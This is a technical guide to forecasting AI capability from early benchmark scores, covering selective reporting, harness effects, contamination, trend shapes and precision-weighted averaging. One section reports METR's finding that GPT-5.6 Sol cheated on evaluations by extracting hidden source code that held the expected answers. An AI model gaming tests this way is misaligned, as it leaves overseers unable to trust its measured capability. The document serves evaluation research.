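A tester with a fixed number of items should usually spread them over several benchmarks to estimate general capability. Suppose the total noise on a 500-item benchmark is 8 percentage points at a score of 50%. Random sampling of items contributes only about 2.2 points. The model's particular strengths and the test settings contribute about 7.7 points (the two add as squares, so they don't sum to 8), and using more items from the same benchmark would not reduce that part.

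If she instead runs 50 items on each of ten such benchmarks, the sampling error on each rises to 7.1 points and the total noise to 10.4. But the average over the ten has an error of 3.3 points if the errors are independent, and about 5.2 if the non-sampling errors have a correlation of 0.3 between benchmarks. Both are smaller than the 8-point error she gets by running all 500 items on one benchmark.

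## Correcting for which results arrive first

A model's first results are rarely a fair sample of the results to come, although the formulas for combining several scores treat them as one. Developers choose which scores to publish at launch, outside testers may have had only an early version of the model, and some tests are too easy to measure its capability. Many of the resulting errors have a predictable direction, so a forecaster who knows their usual size can subtract them.

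### Scores missing at random and not at random

Statisticians call a score missing at random if the chance that it is missing doesn't depend on its value, given the known scores and the nature of the test. Suppose all developers publish agentic benchmark scores two weeks late because the tests take longer to run. The late scores may be lower than the early ones, but only because the benchmarks are harder. The ECI's difficulty estimates already allow for that, so the early scores still give an unbiased estimate of capability.

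If a developer withholds a score because the model did badly, the score is missing not at random. Adjusting for benchmark difficulty doesn't correct for this, because the published scores are the ones where the model did unusually well for its capability.

As an invented example, take a model with a true ECI of 150. Its developer runs ten benchmarks, and each score implies a capability with an error of about 3 points:

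145, 147, 148, 149, 150, 150, 151, 152, 153, 155

The ten results average 150. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average is 152.75, which is 2.75 points too high. These four also vary less than the full ten, with a standard deviation of 1.7 instead of 2.9. A forecaster who estimated her error from that smaller spread would put it at about 0.9 points, a third of the actual error.

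The size of the bias depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors of 3 ECI points.

| Benchmarks run | Average bias from publishing the best four (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 5.1 |

The forecaster sees four scores in every case, so she can't tell which row applies. The bias is somewhat smaller if the errors are correlated, because choosing among scores has no effect on an error they all share. With a correlation of 0.3, the bias for ten benchmarks falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

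Tests of BenchPress, the method for predicting missing scores, don't measure this bias, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid published scores at random and could not test predictions of scores that developers never published. On 27 newly released models, the median error fell from 9.2 percentage points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten, partly because each known score counted as a prediction with no error.

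### What developers publish

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

This doesn't prove that developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues read press releases and blog posts, which leave out scores that appear only in longer technical documents, and a benchmark may be rare simply because it is new. But with so little overlap, a developer can easily choose which scores to report, and outsiders will seldom notice an omission. The forecaster's best check is to compare the announcement with the same developer's previous one. If the new announcement omits a benchmark on which the last model scored only 40%, she should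 suspect that the new model did poorly on it.

The popular benchmarks also test some abilities more than others. Of the 15 that developers highlighted most often, ten test mathematics at least in part. Launch scores will therefore tend to overstate the overall capability of a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which scored four ECI points higher in mathematics than overall.

The BenchPress data could show how much of the public record comes from developers, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures that seem to conflict. They write in one place that roughly half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, and in another that roughly four in five come from the developer's own materials.

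Launch announcements may explain the difference, because they usually list competitors' scores too. If the second figure includes scores from any developer's documents, about half of the scores come from the model's own developer, three-tenths from a rival and a fifth from leaderboards and other outside sources. This is a guess, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't explain the discrepancy. Their published data, Microsoft's *benchpress-score-matrix*, list the developer, source address and source type for every score, so a forecaster who needs the exact split can count it. Without that count, a reasonable range for the share from models' own developers is a half to four-fifths.

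The split matters because a rival has no reason to inflate the model's score, although it may copy the developer's figure. BenchPress also favours developers' scores when sources disagree, because it keeps the score from the launch announcement over one from a leaderboard. The August 2026 version stores 2,756 alternative scores alongside its 8,713 main ones. When a main score and its alternative come from the developer and an outside tester, the difference between them is direct evidence of how far off developers' scores are.

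Two such differences are well known. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath was also about six points higher than Epoch AI's. These gaps are probably larger than is typical, because small ones attract no attention.

Independent results can be selective too. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

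### Early versions of a model

Outside testers often get access to a checkpoint, a version that the developer saved during training, before the final model exists. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier one completed it in 3 of 10, according to gentic.news's summary of AISI's results.

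The success rate doubled, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had the same chance of success, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 37% by Fisher's exact test. If AISI had found the same two rates with 30 attempts each, the probability would have been about 4%.

Other results suggest that the improvement was real. The later checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the April version scores well above an early internal one on an index built from several cybersecurity benchmarks. Results from early checkpoints are therefore likely to understate the finished model's capability, but the two success rates don't show by how much.

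### Differences in test set-up

The choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

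| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. Changing only the harness shifted the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. More reasoning effort helped a lot in the Standard harness, but the Provider Adapter scores were all within about three points of each other.

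Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools. A forecaster makes an error only if she compares an early score from one harness with a target or trend from the other. Many people did this in September 2026, when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol would also benefit from a different set-up.

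The direction of this error depends on what is being forecast. A developer's tuned result will usually be too high as a forecast of what an independent tester will find with plain settings. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the ECI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a result from plain settings will usually be too low as a forecast of the ECI. Taking the highest score raises the final figure even if no setting is better than the others. If three settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 2 percentage points, the highest score will be 1.7 points above the first one on average.

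Plain settings can also bias the trend. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task to compare them over time. In its simulated network attacks, it allows up to 100 million and expects performance to improve further beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the fixed limit understates their capabilities more than those of older models and makes progress look slower than it is.

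### Cheating in evaluations

Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depends mainly on how it scores the attempts in which Sol cheated.

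| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon doubles about every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the figure too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success makes the figure too high. Leaving the attempts out leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

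METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol's capability was not significantly beyond that of the best existing models. Sol's ECI score of 161.1 supports this, since it was about two points below the trend line on Sol's release date. A forecaster who accepted METR's 270-hour measurement would have done much worse than one who ignored it and used the trend.

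If she does need a time horizon for Sol, she should use 11.3 hours, because METR scored earlier models by the same rule. She shouldn't assume that the next model will cheat equally often, because METR believes the wording of the prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

### Measurement ceilings

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports. AISI's cybersecurity tasks have the same problem. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

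A score at a test's ceiling is a lower bound on the model's capability. METR gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and a forecaster who records this as 16 will probably underestimate the model. If she does the same for the next few models, the trend will seem to level off because the test has too few hard tasks.

With so few long tasks, even the lower bound is uncertain. If Mythos Preview could solve only 61% of cybersecurity tasks of that length, below the 80% that AISI's time horizon requires, it would still have a 5% chance of solving six out of six.

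### Corrections to the benchmark

Benchmark makers sometimes find mistakes in a test after they have published scores on it. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4. These errors made the early scores far too low, so Epoch AI rescales them to make the highest achievable score 100%. A model that got 30% on the old Tier 4 solved half of the 60% of problems that were sound, so its score becomes 50%. If Epoch AI has also tested the model on the corrected second version, it uses only that score.

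METR's March 2026 fix to its time horizons had the opposite effect, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. A cut of that size would reduce the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256. That difference equals only four to six weeks of progress at recent rates of growth and is small compared with the model's original range of 170 to 729 minutes.

A correction to a benchmark does little harm if it changes the trend and the new model's score by the same proportion. It causes an error when the forecaster compares an old score with a trend or target based on the corrected benchmark, so she should record the benchmark version with every score.

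### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw the test questions during training and could memorize the answers. Baack and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, also describe a milder form, in which a developer trains the model for a known type of test without using the actual questions. Both make scores too high.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, the model could solve half of them without having seen them before, and 20 were in its training data. If it gets all 20 of those right and half of the rest, it scores 60% instead of 50%. The extra 10 percentage points would overstate its capability by about two ECI points on ARC-AGI's curve and about five on WeirdML's flatter curve.

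Contamination is hard to correct because it usually affects the final figure as well. If independent testers run the same contaminated questions, they get the same inflated score, and the early result looks accurate. A forecaster can detect the problem only by comparing the score with results on similar questions written after the model's training ended.

### Estimating the bias from past releases

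For most of the other errors, the forecaster can estimate the bias from past releases. For each release, she subtracts the settled figure, taken at a fixed time such as three months after launch, from the capability implied by the first results. The average of these differences is her estimate of the bias, and their variance shows how much error will remain after she removes it. As with revisions to GDP, she can remove only the part of the difference that recurs.

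She should do this separately for developers' scores and independent ones. The table uses invented differences, in ECI points, from five past releases.

| Source of first results | First estimate minus settled figure | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +3, +1, +4, +2, +5 | +3 | 2.5 |
| Independent testers | −1, +1, −2, 0, −3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Both together | all ten | +1 | 6.7 |

To get each variance, she divides the sum of squared distances from the average by one less than the number of differences. The error of a corrected estimate also includes uncertainty about the bias itself:

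squared error = variance × (1 + 1/number of past releases)

If a developer's launch scores for a new model imply an ECI of 168, the corrected estimate is 165, with an error of 1.7. A forecaster who mixed the two sources would subtract only one point and get 167, with an error of 2.7.

The variance in the table already includes the ordinary noise in the first scores. If she has calculated that noise separately, she should add only the variance beyond it. For example, if the calculated squared error for the five past launches averaged 1.0, selection and differences in testing account for the other 1.5. For a new launch with more scores, she would add that 1.5 to the launch's own calculated squared error.

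Correcting for a small bias can make the forecast worse. The correction removes the squared bias from the mean squared error but adds the variance divided by the number of releases, which is 0.5 for each source. Chance also inflates the square of the observed bias by about 0.5 on average, so she should correct only if the observed square is more than 1.0. The developers' bias has a square of 9, well above that threshold. The independent testers' bias has a square of exactly 1, so correcting for it would make little difference.

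Real records are often this short or shorter. Three pairs of ECI scores mentioned earlier compare an early version of a model with a later one.

| Early version | Later version | Difference (early minus later) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 135.8 | o1, 142.7 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), 149.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August), 155.2 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 145.8 | −1.2 |

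The early versions scored 4.7 points lower than the later ones on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If a forecaster added 4.7 points to a new early version's score, she would still have an error of about 3.5 points. Much of the difference may be ordinary progress by the developer, because three or four months passed between the versions in each pair, and the frontier rises by 3.5 to 4.7 points in that time. The correction therefore makes sense if she is forecasting the later version's score, but not if she is forecasting the score of the version already on sale.

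A past bias is also a poor guide after a developer or tester changes its methods. For example, once ARC Prize began reporting results from a second harness, differences based only on the Standard harness no longer applied to every new score. Recent releases from the same developer are the most relevant, but there may be only two or three, so a forecaster may have to include other developers' releases and accept a larger variance.

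### When there is no history

For a new kind of test or a new developer, the forecaster has no past differences to average, so she should write down a plausible range for the bias and widen her interval accordingly. If every value in the range is equally likely, the variance of the bias is the square of the range's width, divided by 12.

Knowing the direction of a bias can reduce forecast error even if its size is a guess. Suppose the first scores have a calculated error of 1.6 ECI points, and a forecaster thinks the bias is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to +6. She has no reason to move the estimate, but the uncertainty adds 12 to the squared error, which raises the total error to 3.8 points. If she is confident that the developer picked favorable benchmarks, the range narrows to 0 to +6. She should then subtract 3 points from the estimate and add only 3 to the squared error, for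 a total error of 2.4 points.

### Using developers' scores

Despite these problems, forecasters may need to use developers' scores rather than wait for independent ones. Developers' scores are often the only ones available at launch, when a forecast is most useful, and they make up at least half of the BenchPress data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept them, though they are probably too high, because requiring identical test conditions would have left too few scores.

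Once the forecaster has estimated the bias, she can correct the scores and still use them. In the invented record above, developers' scores were three points too high on average, but after the correction they were as accurate as the independent ones. A bias that varies is harder to correct. If a developer publishes the best four of five scores at one launch and the best four of twenty at the next, its scores will be about one point too high the first time and four the second. Subtracting the average bias will correct too much the first time and too little the second. The more the bias varies, the more early results she needs before they forecast better than the trend.

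## Checking whether progress is smooth enough to extrapolate

A trend forecast works only if progress is regular, and whether it is regular depends on the measure the forecaster extrapolates. Scores on a single benchmark can jump while the average over many benchmarks climbs steadily. A forecast from early results depends instead on how quickly the estimate of one model's capability settles as more of its scores come out.

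### Jumps on single benchmarks

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities that they called emergent. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a definition under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, models up to a certain size did no better than random guessing on a task, and larger ones did much better. If Wei and colleagues were right, a forecaster could not have predicted the larger models' scores from those of the smaller models.

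A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When researchers used a smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of the answer, improvement was steady, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

In the 20-step math problem discussed earlier, the scores seem to jump suddenly, but the chance of getting a single step right, which is the twentieth root of the score, rises steadily from 70% to 95%. A forecaster could extrapolate this chance instead of the score, provided the test is large enough to measure the low scores.

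Later work supports part of this explanation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scoring without partial credit can make progress look more sudden than it is. But performance on a few tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, jumped even with partial credit. The dispute continues, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in much smaller models too.

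For many forecasts, the cause of a jump doesn't matter. If the target is an exact-match score, the forecaster has to predict the jump even if a smoother measure would show gradual progress. The smoother measure is still useful as an early sign that the score is about to rise.

Large jumps still happen. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-3 than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released eight weeks earlier and tested with the same harness, although their ECIs differ by only about five points. On a curve with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, five ECI points would have raised Sol's score from 7.8% to about 19%. Either ARC-AGI-3's curve is about three times as steep, or Astra improved much more on this kind of task than in general.

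### Averages over many benchmarks

An average can rise steadily even if none of the benchmarks in it does. Suppose three benchmarks have a slope of 0.21 and difficulties of 140, 150 and 160, and capability rises from 145 to 150 and then to 155.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score at 145 | Score at 150 | Score at 155 | Gain in each step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 74.1% | 89.1% | 95.9% | 15.0, then 6.8 |
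| 150 | 25.9% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 24.1, then 24.1 |
| 160 | 4.1% | 10.9% | 25.9% | 6.8, then 15.0 |
| Average | 34.7% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 15.3, then 15.3 |

The easiest benchmark slows down just as the hardest one speeds up, so the average gains 15.3 points both times.

This works only if the difficulties are spread out. The next table compares the same three benchmarks with three that all have a difficulty of 150.

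| Rise in capability | Average gain, difficulties 140, 150 and 160 | Average gain, all at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 135 to 140 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| 140 to 145 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| 145 to 150 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| 150 to 155 | 15.3 | 24.1 |
| 155 to 160 | 13.9 | 15.0 |
| 160 to 165 | 10.6 | 6.8 |

When all the benchmarks are equally difficult, their average follows the same S-curve as a single benchmark. The average for the spread-out set also slows once capability passes 155, because the set has no benchmark harder than 160. A forecaster might mistake that slowdown for slower AI progress, although capability rose by five points in every row. The ECI reduces this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and adding harder benchmarks over time.

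Averaging also fails to smooth progress when many abilities improve at once. If a new training method raises capability from 145 to 155 in a single release, the average jumps by 30.6 points, and adding more benchmarks won't reduce the jump. The formula for correlated errors applies here too. If the irregularities of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, an average over any number of benchmarks will still be at least 55% as irregular as a single one.

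Averaging across benchmarks seems to help a lot. According to Ho and colleagues, the ECI's curves explain 71% of the variation in scores on a typical benchmark with more than 25 results, so scores on a single benchmark often differ from what its curve predicts. But the record-setting models stay within about a point of their ECI trend line. In the six-benchmark backtest described earlier, date-based forecasts for the best models also improved when they first predicted a general measure of capability.

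*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found gradual progress on work tasks. The study collected over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well AI models did more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. It found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which models suddenly master a narrow group of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study covered only text-based tasks that language models can attempt, so it may have missed jumps on tasks that are still out of reach.

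### How quickly one model's estimate settles

No published study seems to have measured how much a model's ECI typically changes between its first four scores and its fortieth, but there is some indirect evidence.

Ho and colleagues refitted their capability scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate of frontier progress was almost unchanged. Converted to the current scale, it was about 13 ECI points a year, and 95% of the refits gave between 10 and 15. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But a trend averages over many models, so the estimates for individual models could still have moved a lot.

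In another check, Ho and colleagues included models with fewer scores. Most estimates stayed similar, but more models had estimates far above or below what the researchers expected.

Models' estimated capabilities were about three ECI points higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on benchmarks they don't. Selective reporting or training aimed at those tests could explain the gap, but random splits of the benchmarks produced one at least as large 22% of the time on average. With only nine or ten benchmarks in each group, a three-point difference can easily be chance.

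Studies of predicting missing scores report mixed results. In the BenchPress test on newly released models, the median error fell by almost half when the number of known scores rose from one to five. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) reports a harder test on a version of the same data with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Given up to 15 known scores per model, one standard method barely beat predicting each benchmark's average, and the best method's error was only 23% lower than that baseline's. This test used root-mean-squared error, which is more sensitive to large misses than median error. Both results could be right if a few scores are enough to predict most of the others but some remain hard to predict.

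The intervals Epoch AI publishes with the ECI also vary a lot in width. In an edition from around the end of 2025, two Alibaba models had an ECI of about 145.3, but the interval was 13 points wide for Qwen3-Max and 6 points wide for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. If the errors were independent and the models differed only in their number of scores, Qwen3-235B-Thinking would need about five times as many scores as Qwen3-Max. The table doesn't list how many scores each model had, so this can't be checked.

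Between that edition and a later one, the ECIs of o1-preview, o1 and the three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed by 0.4 to 0.6 points. All five models had been out for at least six months, so most of their scores were probably already available. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1's ECI rose from 164 to 166 within two months of its release. This fits the idea that estimates move most when a model is new, but this is evidence from only one new model, and other models' scores can also shift its ECI.

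The forecaster can calculate how much movement to expect if later scores are of the same kind as the early ones:

squared movement = (error of one score)² × (1 − r) × (1/n − 1/N)

Here n is the current number of scores, N is the later number, and r is the correlation between the scores' errors. If each score has an error of 3 ECI points and the correlation is 0.3, the estimate will typically move by 1.2 points as the number of scores grows from 4 to 40. A two-point move, like Claude Fable 5.1's, would not be surprising.

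An estimate can stop changing as new scores come in and still be wrong, because an error shared by all the scores doesn't make the estimate change. If every new batch of scores shifts the estimate in the same direction, the early scores were probably unrepresentative.

### The acceleration of 2024

Even a steady trend can change pace. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The scores of four record-setting models from the same edition of the ECI show that the change was uneven.

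| Period | Models | Gain in ECI | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to o1 | 15.0 | 22 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1 to GPT-5 | 7.7 | 12 |

The early figures are very uncertain, since GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. Still, the table looks like a jump in 2024 followed by a faster trend, more than a simple change of slope.

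Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight types of curve to four measures of capability. For each measure, it fitted the curves to the earliest models, predicted the next six months, added one more model and repeated. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether growth changed once or is still speeding up.

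The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that these limits differ from what developers have recently trained for. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

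Accelerations are also hard to confirm while they are happening. Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On the real data, it estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. Forecasters who switch to a steeper trend line at the first sign of acceleration will often be reacting to noise, but waiting for proof will leave them using an outdated line for months.

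### Exponential or S-shaped growth

The opposite risk is that progress is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's time horizons support this at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + exp(−(a × release date + b)))

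The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, its inflection point, and flattened after that. It typically missed the 15 horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favors the S-curve. It has one more adjustable number than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues chose its values to minimize errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The total error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models, because even a large percentage error on GPT-2's horizon is tiny in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it.

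Later measurements contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in June 2025. The curve must have been below 293 minutes then, because that is METR's current estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the 15 models had a horizon that long. Its ceiling is therefore below 586 minutes, or about 10 hours. METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and its main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. These figures are imprecise, and a METR (2026) note by one of its main researchers warns that many people overstate their precision. But all three would have to be too high for the S-curve to be right.

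On an S-curve, percentage growth slows from the start and has fallen by half at the inflection point. In METR's data, growth has instead sped up. The doubling time from 2024 on is less than half the doubling time for the whole period since 2019.

Ge and colleagues also propose a more complex model, in which the horizon depends on two technologies:

horizon = constant × base capability × (1 + constant × reasoning capability)

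Base capability and reasoning capability each follow an S-curve, with fitted inflection points of 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026 respectively. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, multiplying several staggered S-curves gives roughly exponential growth until the last one levels off. Adding staggered S-curves, as in the averaging example above, gives a roughly straight line instead. If their model is right, exponential growth will continue only as long as developers keep finding breakthroughs as important as reasoning.

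This version is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. GPT-6 Astra's ECI in September 2026 was within a point of the trend, which is weak evidence against a sudden slowdown. But an S-curve flattens gradually, so one model three months after the inflection point can't rule one out.

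Data from the early part of an S-curve can't reveal its ceiling either. The table compares a curve with the exponential it initially follows.

| Progress towards the ceiling | Exponential forecast divided by actual value |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.33 |
| 50% | 2.00 |

A single time horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two, so a forecaster might not notice that growth is following an S-curve rather than an exponential until progress is halfway to the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, because no process can grow forever. But this doesn't help with a forecast for next month unless the forecaster has some evidence of when growth will slow.

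### Whether the scale has equal units

All these tests assume that a gain of one unit means the same at every point on the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so asking whether capability itself is rising steadily is not meaningful. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) had made a similar objection to benchmark scores.

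Lewis points out that if time horizons measured capability in equal units, the 426-minute gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. The same data look like an explosion on a linear graph and fairly steady growth on a logarithmic one.

The ECI's units depend on the assumed shape of the curve linking capability to scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% instead of an S-curve, and it fitted the scores equally well. On ARC-AGI's S-curve, going from 50% to 80% takes 6.6 ECI points and going from 80% to 95% takes 7.4. With the straight line, the second gain would take half as many points as the first. Lewis accepts that the overall upward trend would look much the same with either shape, but comparisons between individual models could change.

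Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration may be partly an artefact of the tests. The benchmarks introduced since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, and many of them test the multi-step reasoning that newer models are good at. METR's test changes similarly partway up its scale, from very short software tasks to longer ones. If the statistical models don't fully correct for this, steady progress would seem to speed up on both measures at about the same time. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a relatively gentle slope. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and he didn't refit the ECI on older and newer benchmarks separately.

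Epoch AI calculates the ECI without release dates, so it did not build the trend into the scale. But the scale's units may still be unequal, and changes in the benchmarks may still have had an effect. Ho and colleagues' test of dropping benchmarks at random doesn't rule out either possibility, because it left the mix of old and new benchmarks roughly the same.

But forecasting doesn't require equal units. If the forecaster fits the trend and defines the target on the same scale, she only needs the pattern on that scale to continue. The choice of scale matters more the further ahead she looks. Suppose the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is repeated. Adding the same number of minutes gives a time horizon of 19 hours, while multiplying by the same factor gives 29. For half a step, the forecasts are 16 and 19 hours. She should use the scale on which past progress has been closest to a straight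 line, which for time horizons is the logarithmic one, and keep the extrapolation short.

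## Combining the trend with the partial results

A forecaster can average a trend forecast and a set of early scores once she has put both on the same scale and corrected any bias she can measure. Their errors determine how much weight each should get.

### The precision-weighted average

If the partial results get a weight of w, the trend gets 1 − w:

combined estimate = (1 − w) × trend forecast + w × partial estimate

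Suppose neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent. The squared error of the combination is then:

combined squared error = (1 − w)² × trend squared error + w² × partial squared error

Raising w lets in more error from the partial results and less from the trend. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens at:

w = trend squared error / (trend squared error + partial squared error)

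This gives each estimate a weight proportional to its precision. Substituting this w into the previous formula shows that the precisions add up:

1 / combined squared error = 1 / trend squared error + 1 / partial squared error

For example, suppose the trend puts a new model at an ECI of 166, with an error of 3, and its partial results imply 160, with an error of 2.9. The squared errors are 9 and 8.5, so the partial results get 9/17.5, or 51%, of the weight. The combined estimate is 162.9, with an error of 2.1, which is smaller than either original error.

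Even the worse of two estimates deserves some weight. If its error is twice as large as the other's, it should still get 20%.

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the Kalman filter from this average. Rudolf Kálmán invented the filter in 1960, and engineers use it to track things like spacecraft from noisy measurements. Like the smoother in the economists' nowcasting model, it repeatedly makes a prediction and corrects it with new data. A forecaster judging one new model does this once, with the trend as the prediction and the early scores as the measurement. The same average, rearranged, is the correction step:

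combined estimate = trend forecast + w × (partial estimate − trend forecast)

combined squared error = (1 − w) × trend squared error

Engineers call w the Kalman gain. The difference in brackets is the surprise in the early scores, like the news in an economic nowcast. Here it is −6 points, so a gain of 0.51 lowers the estimate by 3.1 points. GDPNow's weights shift towards the monthly data as a quarter goes on, much as the gain rises when measurements improve.

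Pei and colleagues stress that the formula needs only the variances of the errors. It gives the best fixed weight even if the errors aren't normally distributed, but in that case a rule that changes the weight according to the size of the surprise can do better.

### Counting the trend only once

The average is valid only if the partial estimate doesn't already include the trend. The ECI meets this condition because Epoch AI fits it without using release dates or favoring any level of capability beforehand.

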